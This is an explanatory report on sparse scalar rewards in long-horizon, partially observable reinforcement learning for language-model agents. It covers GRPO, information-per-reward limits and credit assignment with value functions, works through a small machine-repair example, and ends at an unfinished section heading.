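# Sparse scalar rewards in long tasks with hidden state, and the richer feedback proposed instead

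## What are scalar rewards, long horizons and hidden state?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts on an environment, observes the result, acts again, and at some point receives a scalar reward, a single number that scores how well it did. Training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more frequent, without anyone showing the agent the right action. Researchers first used these methods on games and robots, and more recently on large language models, which now work as agents that browse websites, call software tools, and write and debug code.

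The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task (older texts say "episode" or "trajectory"). The horizon is the number of actions or turns in a rollout. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates these terms with TextWorld, a text adventure game. The agent outputs "go south", the game returns "You are in front of a garden", and the exchange continues until the game ends. Each action is a whole command made up of several tokens, which are the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

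The length of a horizon depends on the unit used to measure it. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counts each token as one action when a model solves a mathematics problem in a single reply, which gives about 500 actions for an easy problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. For agents, Zhang counts turns, each consisting of a full reply and the environment's response. A typical rollout has 10 to 100 turns, sometimes more, and routinely runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one software-engineering set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

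The return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which encourages the agent to finish sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a factor of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A task with a known last step needs no discount, and if its only reward comes at that step, the return is that reward.

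A reward is sparse if it is zero or absent at nearly every step. Language-model agents usually train on very sparse rewards. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns one number between 0 and 1 after the last turn. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) rewards tool-use and coding agents only at the end, for completing the task. Both use outcome rewards, which score only the final result. A process reward scores an intermediate step. For a mathematical proof, checking the final answer gives an outcome reward, while checking each line gives process rewards. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring, such as a test suite, a person or another model.

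### Hidden state and belief

The state of an environment is the full set of facts that determine what can happen next. A chess player can see the whole board, but part of the state is hidden from an agent debugging a program, which sees only the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. Many places might have the same view of a door, and each might call for a different action.

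The standard mathematical model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets it out for language-model agents with these parts:

- a set of states, of which the environment occupies one, $s_t$, at each turn $t$, starting from a state drawn at random;
- a set of actions $a_t$ open to the agent;
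- a set of observations $o_t$, with a rule for how likely each observation is in each state;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone (this is the "Markov" property);
- a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and a discount factor.

Since the agent cannot see $s_t$, its policy must choose actions based on the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, which for a language model is the text in its prompt. If the observations reveal the state completely, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses this contrast to distinguish earlier training of language models, which rewarded single answers and so amounts to a one-step decision process, from the training of agents, which take many steps and see only part of the state.

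The belief is the agent's current estimate of the hidden state. In the exact theory, it is a probability for every possible state given the history, $b_t = p(s_t \mid h_t)$. Each observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the states that made the observation likely. An agent with the correct belief could discard the history, because nothing else in the history would help it choose the next action. Murphy stresses that computing exact beliefs, and the best policy based on them, is intractable in general. Practical agents therefore act on the history or some summary of it. In a small enough problem, though, one can work out the belief by hand.

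### A machine with eight parts

Suppose a machine has stopped because one of its eight parts is faulty, and each part is equally likely to be the faulty one. An agent may run up to three tests. In each test, it chooses a set of parts and learns whether the set includes the faulty one. After testing, it replaces one part. The reward is 1 if the machine then works and 0 if it does not, and the tests earn nothing.

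Here the hidden state is the identity of the faulty part, the observations are the answers "yes" and "no", and the horizon is at most four. The reward is a sparse outcome reward. The agent's initial belief gives each part a 1/8 probability of being the faulty one.

An agent that skips the tests and replaces a part at random succeeds one time in eight. An agent that always tests half of the remaining candidates never fails. If the fault is in part 6, for example, its rollout might go like this:

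| Action | Observation | Parts still possible | Belief in each | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test parts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | No | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Test parts 5 and 6 | Yes | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Test part 5 | No | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace part 6 | Machine works | | | 1 |

The same procedure works wherever the fault lies, since three halvings take eight candidates down to one.

Some policies use the tests badly and succeed at a rate between these two. For example, an agent might test parts 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and guess among the other five if every answer is no. The tests find the fault with probability 3/8, and the guess adds 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/8, so this agent succeeds half the time. As long as an agent replaces a part that could still be faulty, its chance of success is the number of different patterns of answers it can receive, divided by eight. Guessing without tests has one pattern (the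 empty one), testing parts singly has four, and halving has eight. Three yes-or-no answers can form at most eight patterns, so three is the smallest number of tests that can guarantee success.

### How a reward changes a policy

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which are together written $\theta$. Training looks for weights that make the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average over many rollouts, as high as possible. Policy-gradient methods do this in small steps, each in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. That direction is the gradient, and for a rollout $\tau$ of $T$ actions with return $R(\tau)$ it is

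$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) \right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a_k$ after history $h_k$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The formula multiplies this change by the return, sums the results over the actions, and averages over rollouts ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). It has no term for the environment's rules because they do not depend on the weights. A trainer can therefore estimate the gradient by running the policy and recording the returns, without knowing how the environment works.

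REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, runs one rollout and then adjusts the weights slightly. On the eight-part machine, the adjustment after a successful repair makes every action in the rollout more likely in the situation where the agent took it. After a failed repair, the weights do not change, because the update is multiplied by the return, which is 0. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. This refinement changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, because every action precedes that reward.

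Gradient estimates from a few rollouts are very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected return, from each rollout's return. This reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, because action probabilities must sum to one, so adding the same amount to every action's return has no effect on average. It also lets failures contribute to the gradient. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and the policy succeeds one time in eight, subtracting the baseline gives a success 7/8 and a failure −1/8.

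This difference between the result and the expectation is the advantage. The expectation often comes from a value function, a model that predicts future reward as a number. Write $V$ for the expected return from the agent's present situation and $Q$ for the expected return if it takes a particular action there and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is $Q - V$. Suppose either of two parts of the machine could still be the faulty one, and one test is left. The policy is as likely to use the test as to replace a part at once. Testing guarantees success, so its $Q$ is 1, while replacing a part at once succeeds half the time, so its $Q$ is 1/2. $V$ is the average, 3/4. The test therefore has an advantage of +1/4 and the replacement has an advantage of −1/4, so training would make the test more likely.

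For large language models a good value function is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically another model about as large as the policy, and that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when only the last token receives a score. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a value function. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward $R_i$ relative to the group:

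$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. With an outcome reward, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If eight attempts at the machine produce one success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes the figures would be +1 and −1, so dividing by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to a rare success on a hard task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an update as making the model "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". GRPO also limits how strongly a single update can exploit a change in the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

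In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with 64 attempts per question raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Murphy gives about eight attempts as a common group size. Each attempt in *DeepSeekMath* was a single reply to a question, but *SmartSnap* (2025) applies the same formula to an agent's whole rollouts. Every attempt in a group must start from the same state, which, as Murphy notes, is easy to arrange for a written question and much harder for an environment that the agent's own actions have altered.

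### Value functions and critics

Textbooks often call the value function a "critic". In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is the model that predicts the policy's return. In work on language models, "critic" can also mean a model that assesses an attempt in ordinary language, and Zhang finds no direct counterpart to this in classical reinforcement learning. From here on, this report uses "critic" only in this second sense. A critique is the critic's written feedback on what was wrong with an attempt and often how to fix it.

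The eight-part machine shows how much the two outputs differ. Suppose the agent tests parts 1 to 4, gets the answer no, and then tests parts 1 and 2. The second test is wasted, and four candidates remain with one test left, so even perfect play from there succeeds only half the time. A value function that assumes good play would drop from 1 to 0.5. A critic could write that the first test had already cleared parts 1 and 2, and that the agent should have tested parts 5 and 6 instead. Some models produce both kinds of output. Murphy describes generative reward models, which return a score and the reasoning for it, for example that a response is helpful but contains a factual error.

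### Four difficulties

The halving strategy is easy to find on paper but harder for an agent to learn from a final reward of 0 or 1, for four reasons. First, the reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, whether the rollout has four actions or four thousand. Second, the reward may rarely vary. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, or every one succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. Third, it is hard to work out which actions caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment. A failed repair gets the same 0 whether the cause was a wasted first test or a bad final choice. Fourth, the state is hidden, so much of the agent's work is gathering information. A test that rules out half the parts brings no reward when the agent runs it, and a lucky guess gets the same 1 as a careful diagnosis.

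## How much can one number per attempt teach?

One bit is the most that a pass/fail reward can carry, and it usually carries less, because a predictable result is hardly news. Information theory gives an event of probability $q$ a surprise of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average surprise of its reward is the binary entropy:

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

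The agent that skips the tests on the eight-part machine replaces a part at random. A success identifies the faulty part among eight, which gives 3 bits of information. A failure rules out only one part and gives 0.19 bits. Successes come one time in eight, so the average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits per attempt. For an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred, a success gives 6.6 bits but is so rare that the average falls to 0.08. This average is the entropy of the outcome, and it reaches a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely.

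Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce a correct answer. If only one answer is correct, and the model would have produced it with probability $p$, that answer provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. The table compares this with the information from a pass/fail reward. Its last column gives the share of eight-attempt GRPO groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

| Success rate | Pass/fail reward, bits per attempt | Correct answer shown, bits | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
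|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.97 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 92% |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 3.00 | 34% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 92% |

When a model succeeds more than half the time, a pass/fail reward carries more information than the correct answer. But a model that starts with little skill may spend most of its training far below that success rate. A model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would gain 16.6 bits from seeing the right one and 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right. To reach a success rate of one in ten, it must improve tenfold four times. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, as the power laws that describe pretraining suggest, most of the computation is spent while a pass/fail reward carries almost no information.

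### When every attempt scores the same

GRPO loses more at the extremes, because a group whose attempts all score alike teaches it nothing. For a group of $G$ attempts, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

When the success rate is one in eight, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 34% of the time. When it is one in a hundred, they all fail 92% of the time. Increasing the group to 64 attempts lowers these figures to 0.02% and 53%, but takes more compute.

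This loss comes from the algorithm as well as the reward. When eight attempts all fail, a method with a fixed baseline would use that evidence to make all of them less likely, whereas GRPO discards it.

The waste is large on real training sets. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any training. On 51.4% of them, the model's eight answers were all right or all wrong. A trainer can filter out such problems in advance, but the filter becomes outdated as the model improves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates the attempts first and discards groups that are all right or all wrong, so it generates rollouts it never uses. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems into bins by the untrained model's success rate and keeps a running estimate of which bins currently give mixed results. Training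 with it raised accuracy on unseen problems from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for problems picked at random. DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy as Koyluoglu's method.

The best problems to train on are those the model solves about half the time. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that the GRPO gradient is largest there, where entropy also peaks. In a group of eight attempts, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 when four succeed, compared with 5.3 when only one does. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance during training and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a worse model fails more often whatever the cause.

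Choosing which problems to train on cannot help with a problem the model never solves. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. The two models also differ in size, but the researchers separately used supervised training to raise or lower the starting rate. Models with a raised rate learned quickly, while those with a rate near zero learned nothing. A 0.5% rate still yields about one success in 200 attempts, so the smaller model might have learned the quotation with more attempts. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, a low starting rate no longer prevented learning. Lu and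 colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found a similar pattern on a less artificial task, where reinforcement learning improved causal reasoning only in models that were already fairly competent at it.

### Bits per generated token

An attempt may run to thousands or millions of tokens, and the model has to generate all of them to obtain one reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this rate of feedback with that of pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

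Ord estimates that one token of pretraining text can teach a model at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits well into pretraining, when the model can also use the context. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens again gives 3 bits per token.

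The check is loose because it counts every bit of memory as usable. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) cites earlier research that found networks store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the figure would fall to 0.2 bits per token.

Ord assumes that a reasoning attempt in reinforcement learning is at least 10,000 tokens long, since DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used 12,000 to 23,000 on competition mathematics. One bit per attempt is then at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million output tokens per attempt, or a millionth of a bit per token. The software-engineering rollouts in Zhang's survey are between these lengths, at about 131,000 tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per token than pretraining. Even if pretraining provides 0.2 bits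 per token, the gap is 2,000-fold for 10,000-token attempts and 200,000-fold for million-token attempts.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, so a method with a higher limit need not teach more. Finer-grained scores could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. He also notes that much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board, while information about whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

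### How little the update has to hold

Thinking Machines reached the one-bit limit by asking how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to adjust. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The smallest standard add-on for an eight-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. In the company's experiments on mathematics problems, training only this add-on worked as well as training the whole model.

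The company had expected this from counting the information in the rewards. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without worked examples, made 5.3 million attempts, so by the same count its rewards supplied at most about 670 kilobytes.

The limit has a short proof. Let $R$ be the reward function, which the learner does not know. A REINFORCE update is $U = S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the change in the weights that would make the rollout more likely and $A$ is the advantage. Then, given the training history so far,

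$$I(U; R) \le I(S, A; R) = I(A; R \mid S) \le H(A),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The first step holds because multiplying $S$ by $A$ cannot create information. The second holds because $S$ depends on what the agent did and not on how anyone scores it, so by itself it carries nothing about $R$. The last holds because no quantity carries more information than its own entropy. If the advantage can take $B$ distinguishable values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the model and however long the rollout.

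The proof applies only to policy-gradient methods and only to information about the reward function. On the eight-part machine, three well-chosen tests give three bits of information about the fault, but a policy-gradient update does not train the model to predict the test results. As Thinking Machines points out, an algorithm that learned to predict its observations might learn far more from each attempt.

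*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) later shrank the update much further, training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of a frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. However, a table elsewhere in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, which would make the gain much smaller. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, a steadier measure, was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

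Small updates can also work outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) covered mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. Their compressed updates were about 14,800 times smaller than ordinary LoRA updates and kept 84–97% of the performance. They first trained a larger update with reinforcement learning, then trained a smaller one to imitate it token by token. The size of the final update therefore doesn't measure how much information it took to find it.

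### Few bits, but relevant ones

The main explanation for why reinforcement learning works so well, even though a reward supplies very few bits, is that all of those bits bear on the result the trainer wants. Pretraining supplies many more bits about the next token, but most concern phrasing, names and other details that don't affect whether an agent completes its task.

Morris and colleagues offer a version of this as a hypothesis for why supervised training did so much worse with 13 parameters. In their account, when a model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, it generates a great deal of text, but all the useful information is in the rewards, which carry $k \cdot H(p)$ bits, where $p$ is the success rate. For eight attempts at a success rate of one in eight, that is 4.3 bits. The rewards also show which features of the text matter. Features that help the agent succeed appear more often in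 rewarded attempts, so their effect on the weights builds up over many samples. Incidental features appear equally often in rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so their effects cancel. A worked solution doesn't separate the two, so a model trained to reproduce an expert's account of repairing the machine must learn the expert's turns of phrase along with the choice to test half the parts.

The reply applies only to things a model already sometimes does, so the low success rates in the table still matter. A few relevant bits can select among those behaviors, but they cannot supply a language or a body of knowledge. On Ord's figures, pretraining offers about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits. At one bit per attempt, reinforcement learning would need 30 trillion attempts to match that, nearly six million times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a strong starting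 model. Developers often raise the starting success rate with "mid-training", a round of ordinary next-token training on text chosen to resemble the target tasks.

### What the limit leaves open

A reward's entropy sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn from it, but the model may learn less. For example, a reward set by tossing a fair coin has one bit of entropy, the most a pass/fail reward can have, yet it carries no information about which answers are correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved this for random rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then trained models on such rewards.

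They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. A snapshot from the end of pretraining scored 2.5% on arithmetic word problems. Rewarding correct answers raised that score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. A snapshot from early in mid-training started at 13.5%, and random rewards alone raised its score by 26.8 points on average, with four of eight runs ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect of random rewards varied widely across twelve mid-training snapshots, from an average loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Clay and colleagues add that the effect depends on the training problems, and that random rewards over a broad mix of prompts make a model worse.

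Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the model already has but does not use reliably. The question prompts the model to attempt the right kind of task, and some random updates happen to strengthen useful behaviour. Whatever the mechanism, a score can rise a lot when the reward carries no information about correctness. An informative reward can also produce little improvement. Two OLMo snapshots both started at 3.5%, where a correct pass/fail reward carries about 0.2 bits per attempt. Under the same training, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

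The same caution applies to the 26-byte update. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. If so, the 26 bytes measure how much the model had to change to use what it already knew, and a model without that knowledge would need a much larger update.

### Have the gains been narrow?

Ord tried to reconcile his figures with the success of reinforcement learning by hypothesizing that it would produce deep skill in the areas companies chose to train on and less improvement elsewhere. He also predicted that new abilities would surprise developers less often than they had with earlier models.

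Despite the one-bit limit, models and agents trained this way have since improved a great deal, and agents have learned long tasks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best model rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. There are also signs of improvement outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said could find such flaws by itself.

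Breadth is harder to judge. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds that one general dimension dominates the scores, because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. These results are evidence against the idea that models learn isolated skills, but they do not test Ord's hypothesis, which concerned areas that nobody had trained for. If a company improves its pretraining and also runs reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and web browsing, all those scores will rise together whether or not any skill carries over. Finding software flaws is also close to the coding tasks on which companies train most heavily.

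Ord has also argued that it takes about 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when running a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there is little data behind this claim and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

There is little evidence from the areas that would test the hypothesis, where no program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, and it cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, says it is still unclear, after two years of attempts, whether training on checkable tasks improves performance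 on other tasks.

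## Why is it hard to tell which of many actions mattered?

An agent can fail to learn a long task because it never succeeds, which leaves it no successful rollout to learn from. This is the exploration problem. It may also succeed now and then but fail to learn because the reward doesn't show which actions were responsible. This is the credit assignment problem, and a remedy for one problem often doesn't help with the other. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, identify both as fundamental challenges of long tasks with a single final reward.

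### Finding a first success

A combination lock isolates the exploration problem. If a lock takes 20 left-or-right choices in a row and opens for only one sequence, there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Random play opens it about once in a million tries, and has a 39% chance of never opening it in the first million. Only about one GRPO group of 64 attempts in 16,000 would contain a success, and the rest would provide no training signal because their rewards are identical. Credit assignment on this lock is trivial, though, because every choice in the winning sequence was necessary and a trainer is right to reinforce all 20.

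A language model can also fail to earn any reward, even though it doesn't start from random play. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried denser rewards, incentives for varied attempts and better credit assignment on a graph-search task, but none of these helped when the base model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier problems to the training set did help, with no change to the algorithm, and the model eventually solved the original hard task. This works when skill on easy problems carries over to hard ones, so it would not work on the lock, where a short code gives no clue to a long one.

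### Noise from the actions that did not matter

Now suppose that only the seventh of the 20 choices matters, and that going left there always succeeds. Random play succeeds half the time, so exploration is easy and the reward provides a full bit of information. The hard part is finding out that the seventh choice determined the outcome.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each choice and starts by choosing left or right with equal probability. With a baseline of 1/2, each rollout has an advantage of +1/2 or −1/2, and the update moves all 20 numbers by the same amount. The seventh number, which controls the choice that determines success, always moves in the correct direction, because a success reinforces "left" and a failure discourages "right". The other 19 move at random, towards whatever the agent happened to choose in a success and away from whatever it chose in a failure.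 These random moves cancel out over many rollouts, but it takes about 19 rollouts for the noise to shrink to the size of the signal. With 200 choices, it would take about 199.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a general form of this argument (the "critic" in their title is a value function). They define the noise scale $\nu$ as the variance of the gradient estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In the example, $\nu$ is 19. For a rollout of $H$ actions with a final reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the REINFORCE estimate $\hat g$ satisfies

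$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) \le \mathbb{E}\left[ r^2 \left\| \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right\|^2 \right] \le CH,$$

where $C$ is a limit on the average squared length of one action's term. Given the history before it, each action's term averages zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances simply add up. The result is an upper limit, so noise may grow more slowly than the horizon. The noise scale could also grow faster if the average gradient shrank as tasks got longer.

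The noise scale $\nu$ determines roughly how many rollouts an update needs. For an unbiased estimate from $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where 1 means perfect alignment. In the 20-choice task, this cosine is 0.22 for one rollout, 0.71 for 19 and 0.96 for 200.

Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale on two simulated control tasks with horizons from 5 to 200. The noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for swinging up a pendulum, and from 144 to 4,032 for making a jointed figure run. It grew 41-fold and 28-fold as the horizon grew 40-fold, so growth was close to linear. The policies were small networks, and the results might be quite different for a language model.

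The noise also varies across the steps of a rollout. Wang and colleagues show that the expected squared size of an action's gradient, taken with respect to the scores the model converts into probabilities, is $1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2$. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two options and about 0.02 for a choice the model makes with 99% confidence. Uncertain steps therefore cause much larger changes than confident ones, whether or not they affected the result.

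### How a value function spreads a reward backward

A value function $V$ can give each action its own credit. If future rewards are not discounted, the basic quantity is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

which is the reward for an action plus the change in the predicted return. In the task where only the seventh choice matters, an accurate value function predicts 1/2 until that choice and then 1 or 0. So $\delta$ is ±1/2 for the seventh choice and zero for the other 19, and all the noise disappears.

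But the value function has to learn its predictions from the same final reward. Suppose it starts by predicting 0 everywhere, and the agent repeats a successful rollout of five actions. After each rollout, every prediction moves to match the old prediction one step later, plus any reward in between. The first rollout corrects only the prediction just before the last action, the second corrects the one before that, and the fifth corrects the prediction at the start. A task of 64 turns would take 64 rollouts, even if every one succeeded. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) describes this problem in an older family of methods. Most of their updates compare one of the network's predictions with another, so the training error falls quickly towards zero while the predictions are still wrong.

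Training each prediction on the actual final return avoids the delay, but it brings back the noise of all the later actions. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise, with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, an action's credit is the immediate change in the prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credit is the final return minus $V(h_t)$. For values in between, the outcome has less weight the further it is from the action. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 64 turns, the outcome has a weight of only 4% in the first action's credit, and the rest comes from predictions. Wei and colleagues raise $\lambda$ for longer rollouts so that this weight stays about the same regardless of length, at 14% in one setting and 51% in another.

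More rollouts average out noise but do not remove a value function's errors. Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off by comparing GRPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard method that trains a value function alongside the policy. In one comparison, a four-billion-parameter model used a command line for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 rollouts per update, and the two methods were level with 2,048. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computation. These results each come from a single training run, though PPO also led at small batch sizes in nearly all of the repeated control experiments.

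### Least reliable far from the end

In *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026), Liu, Kai and colleagues measured how well PPO's value function judges individual actions. They used two common tests for agents: ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in text, and WebShop, which sets shopping tasks on a simulated website. They stopped rollouts partway, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each one to the end several times. They averaged the results to estimate how good each action was, then sorted the stopping points into thirds by the number of steps remaining.

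On both tests, the value function's explained variance (the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for) fell as the end of the task got further away. Its ranking of alternative actions also worsened, and was close to chance in the furthest third. The decline in ranking matters more because training depends on identifying the better action. A value function can predict returns fairly well just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't compare two actions within a task. Part of the decline in ranking may come from the measurement, since a few continuations give a noisy ranking when two actions differ only slightly in value.

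Liu and colleagues added a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed. Their method, SCALE, credits an action with the change in that prediction, and gives this credit less weight when the predictions have been poor. On AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps, SCALE scored 49.1% on average, compared with 26.7% for PPO. But a version without the success prediction still scored 39.9%, so more than half of the gain over PPO came from other parts of the method.

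Better value predictions may also fail to improve the agent. *T1* (2026) reports that, in runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, training the value function faster brought its explained variance above zero at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat.

Another option is to measure the value of an intermediate state by running extra continuations from it. This takes a lot of compute, so in *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) run them only where they expect the value function to benefit most. They then blend each measured value with the original prediction, counting the prediction as one extra observation. For example, if the prediction was 0.2 and two of three continuations succeed, the new estimate is (0.2 + 2)/4 = 0.55. Finally, they pass these estimates back through the tree of continuations, averaging at each branch.

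On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions to be answered from a fixed collection of documents, FOCUS reached 55.4%, compared with 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO, an earlier branching method. All three had the same budget for generating text. The 90% interval for FOCUS's lead over GRPO is 2.4 to 12.1 points. FOCUS needs an environment that the trainer can copy partway through a task, which rules out many live websites and services.

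### Getting more from the same outcomes

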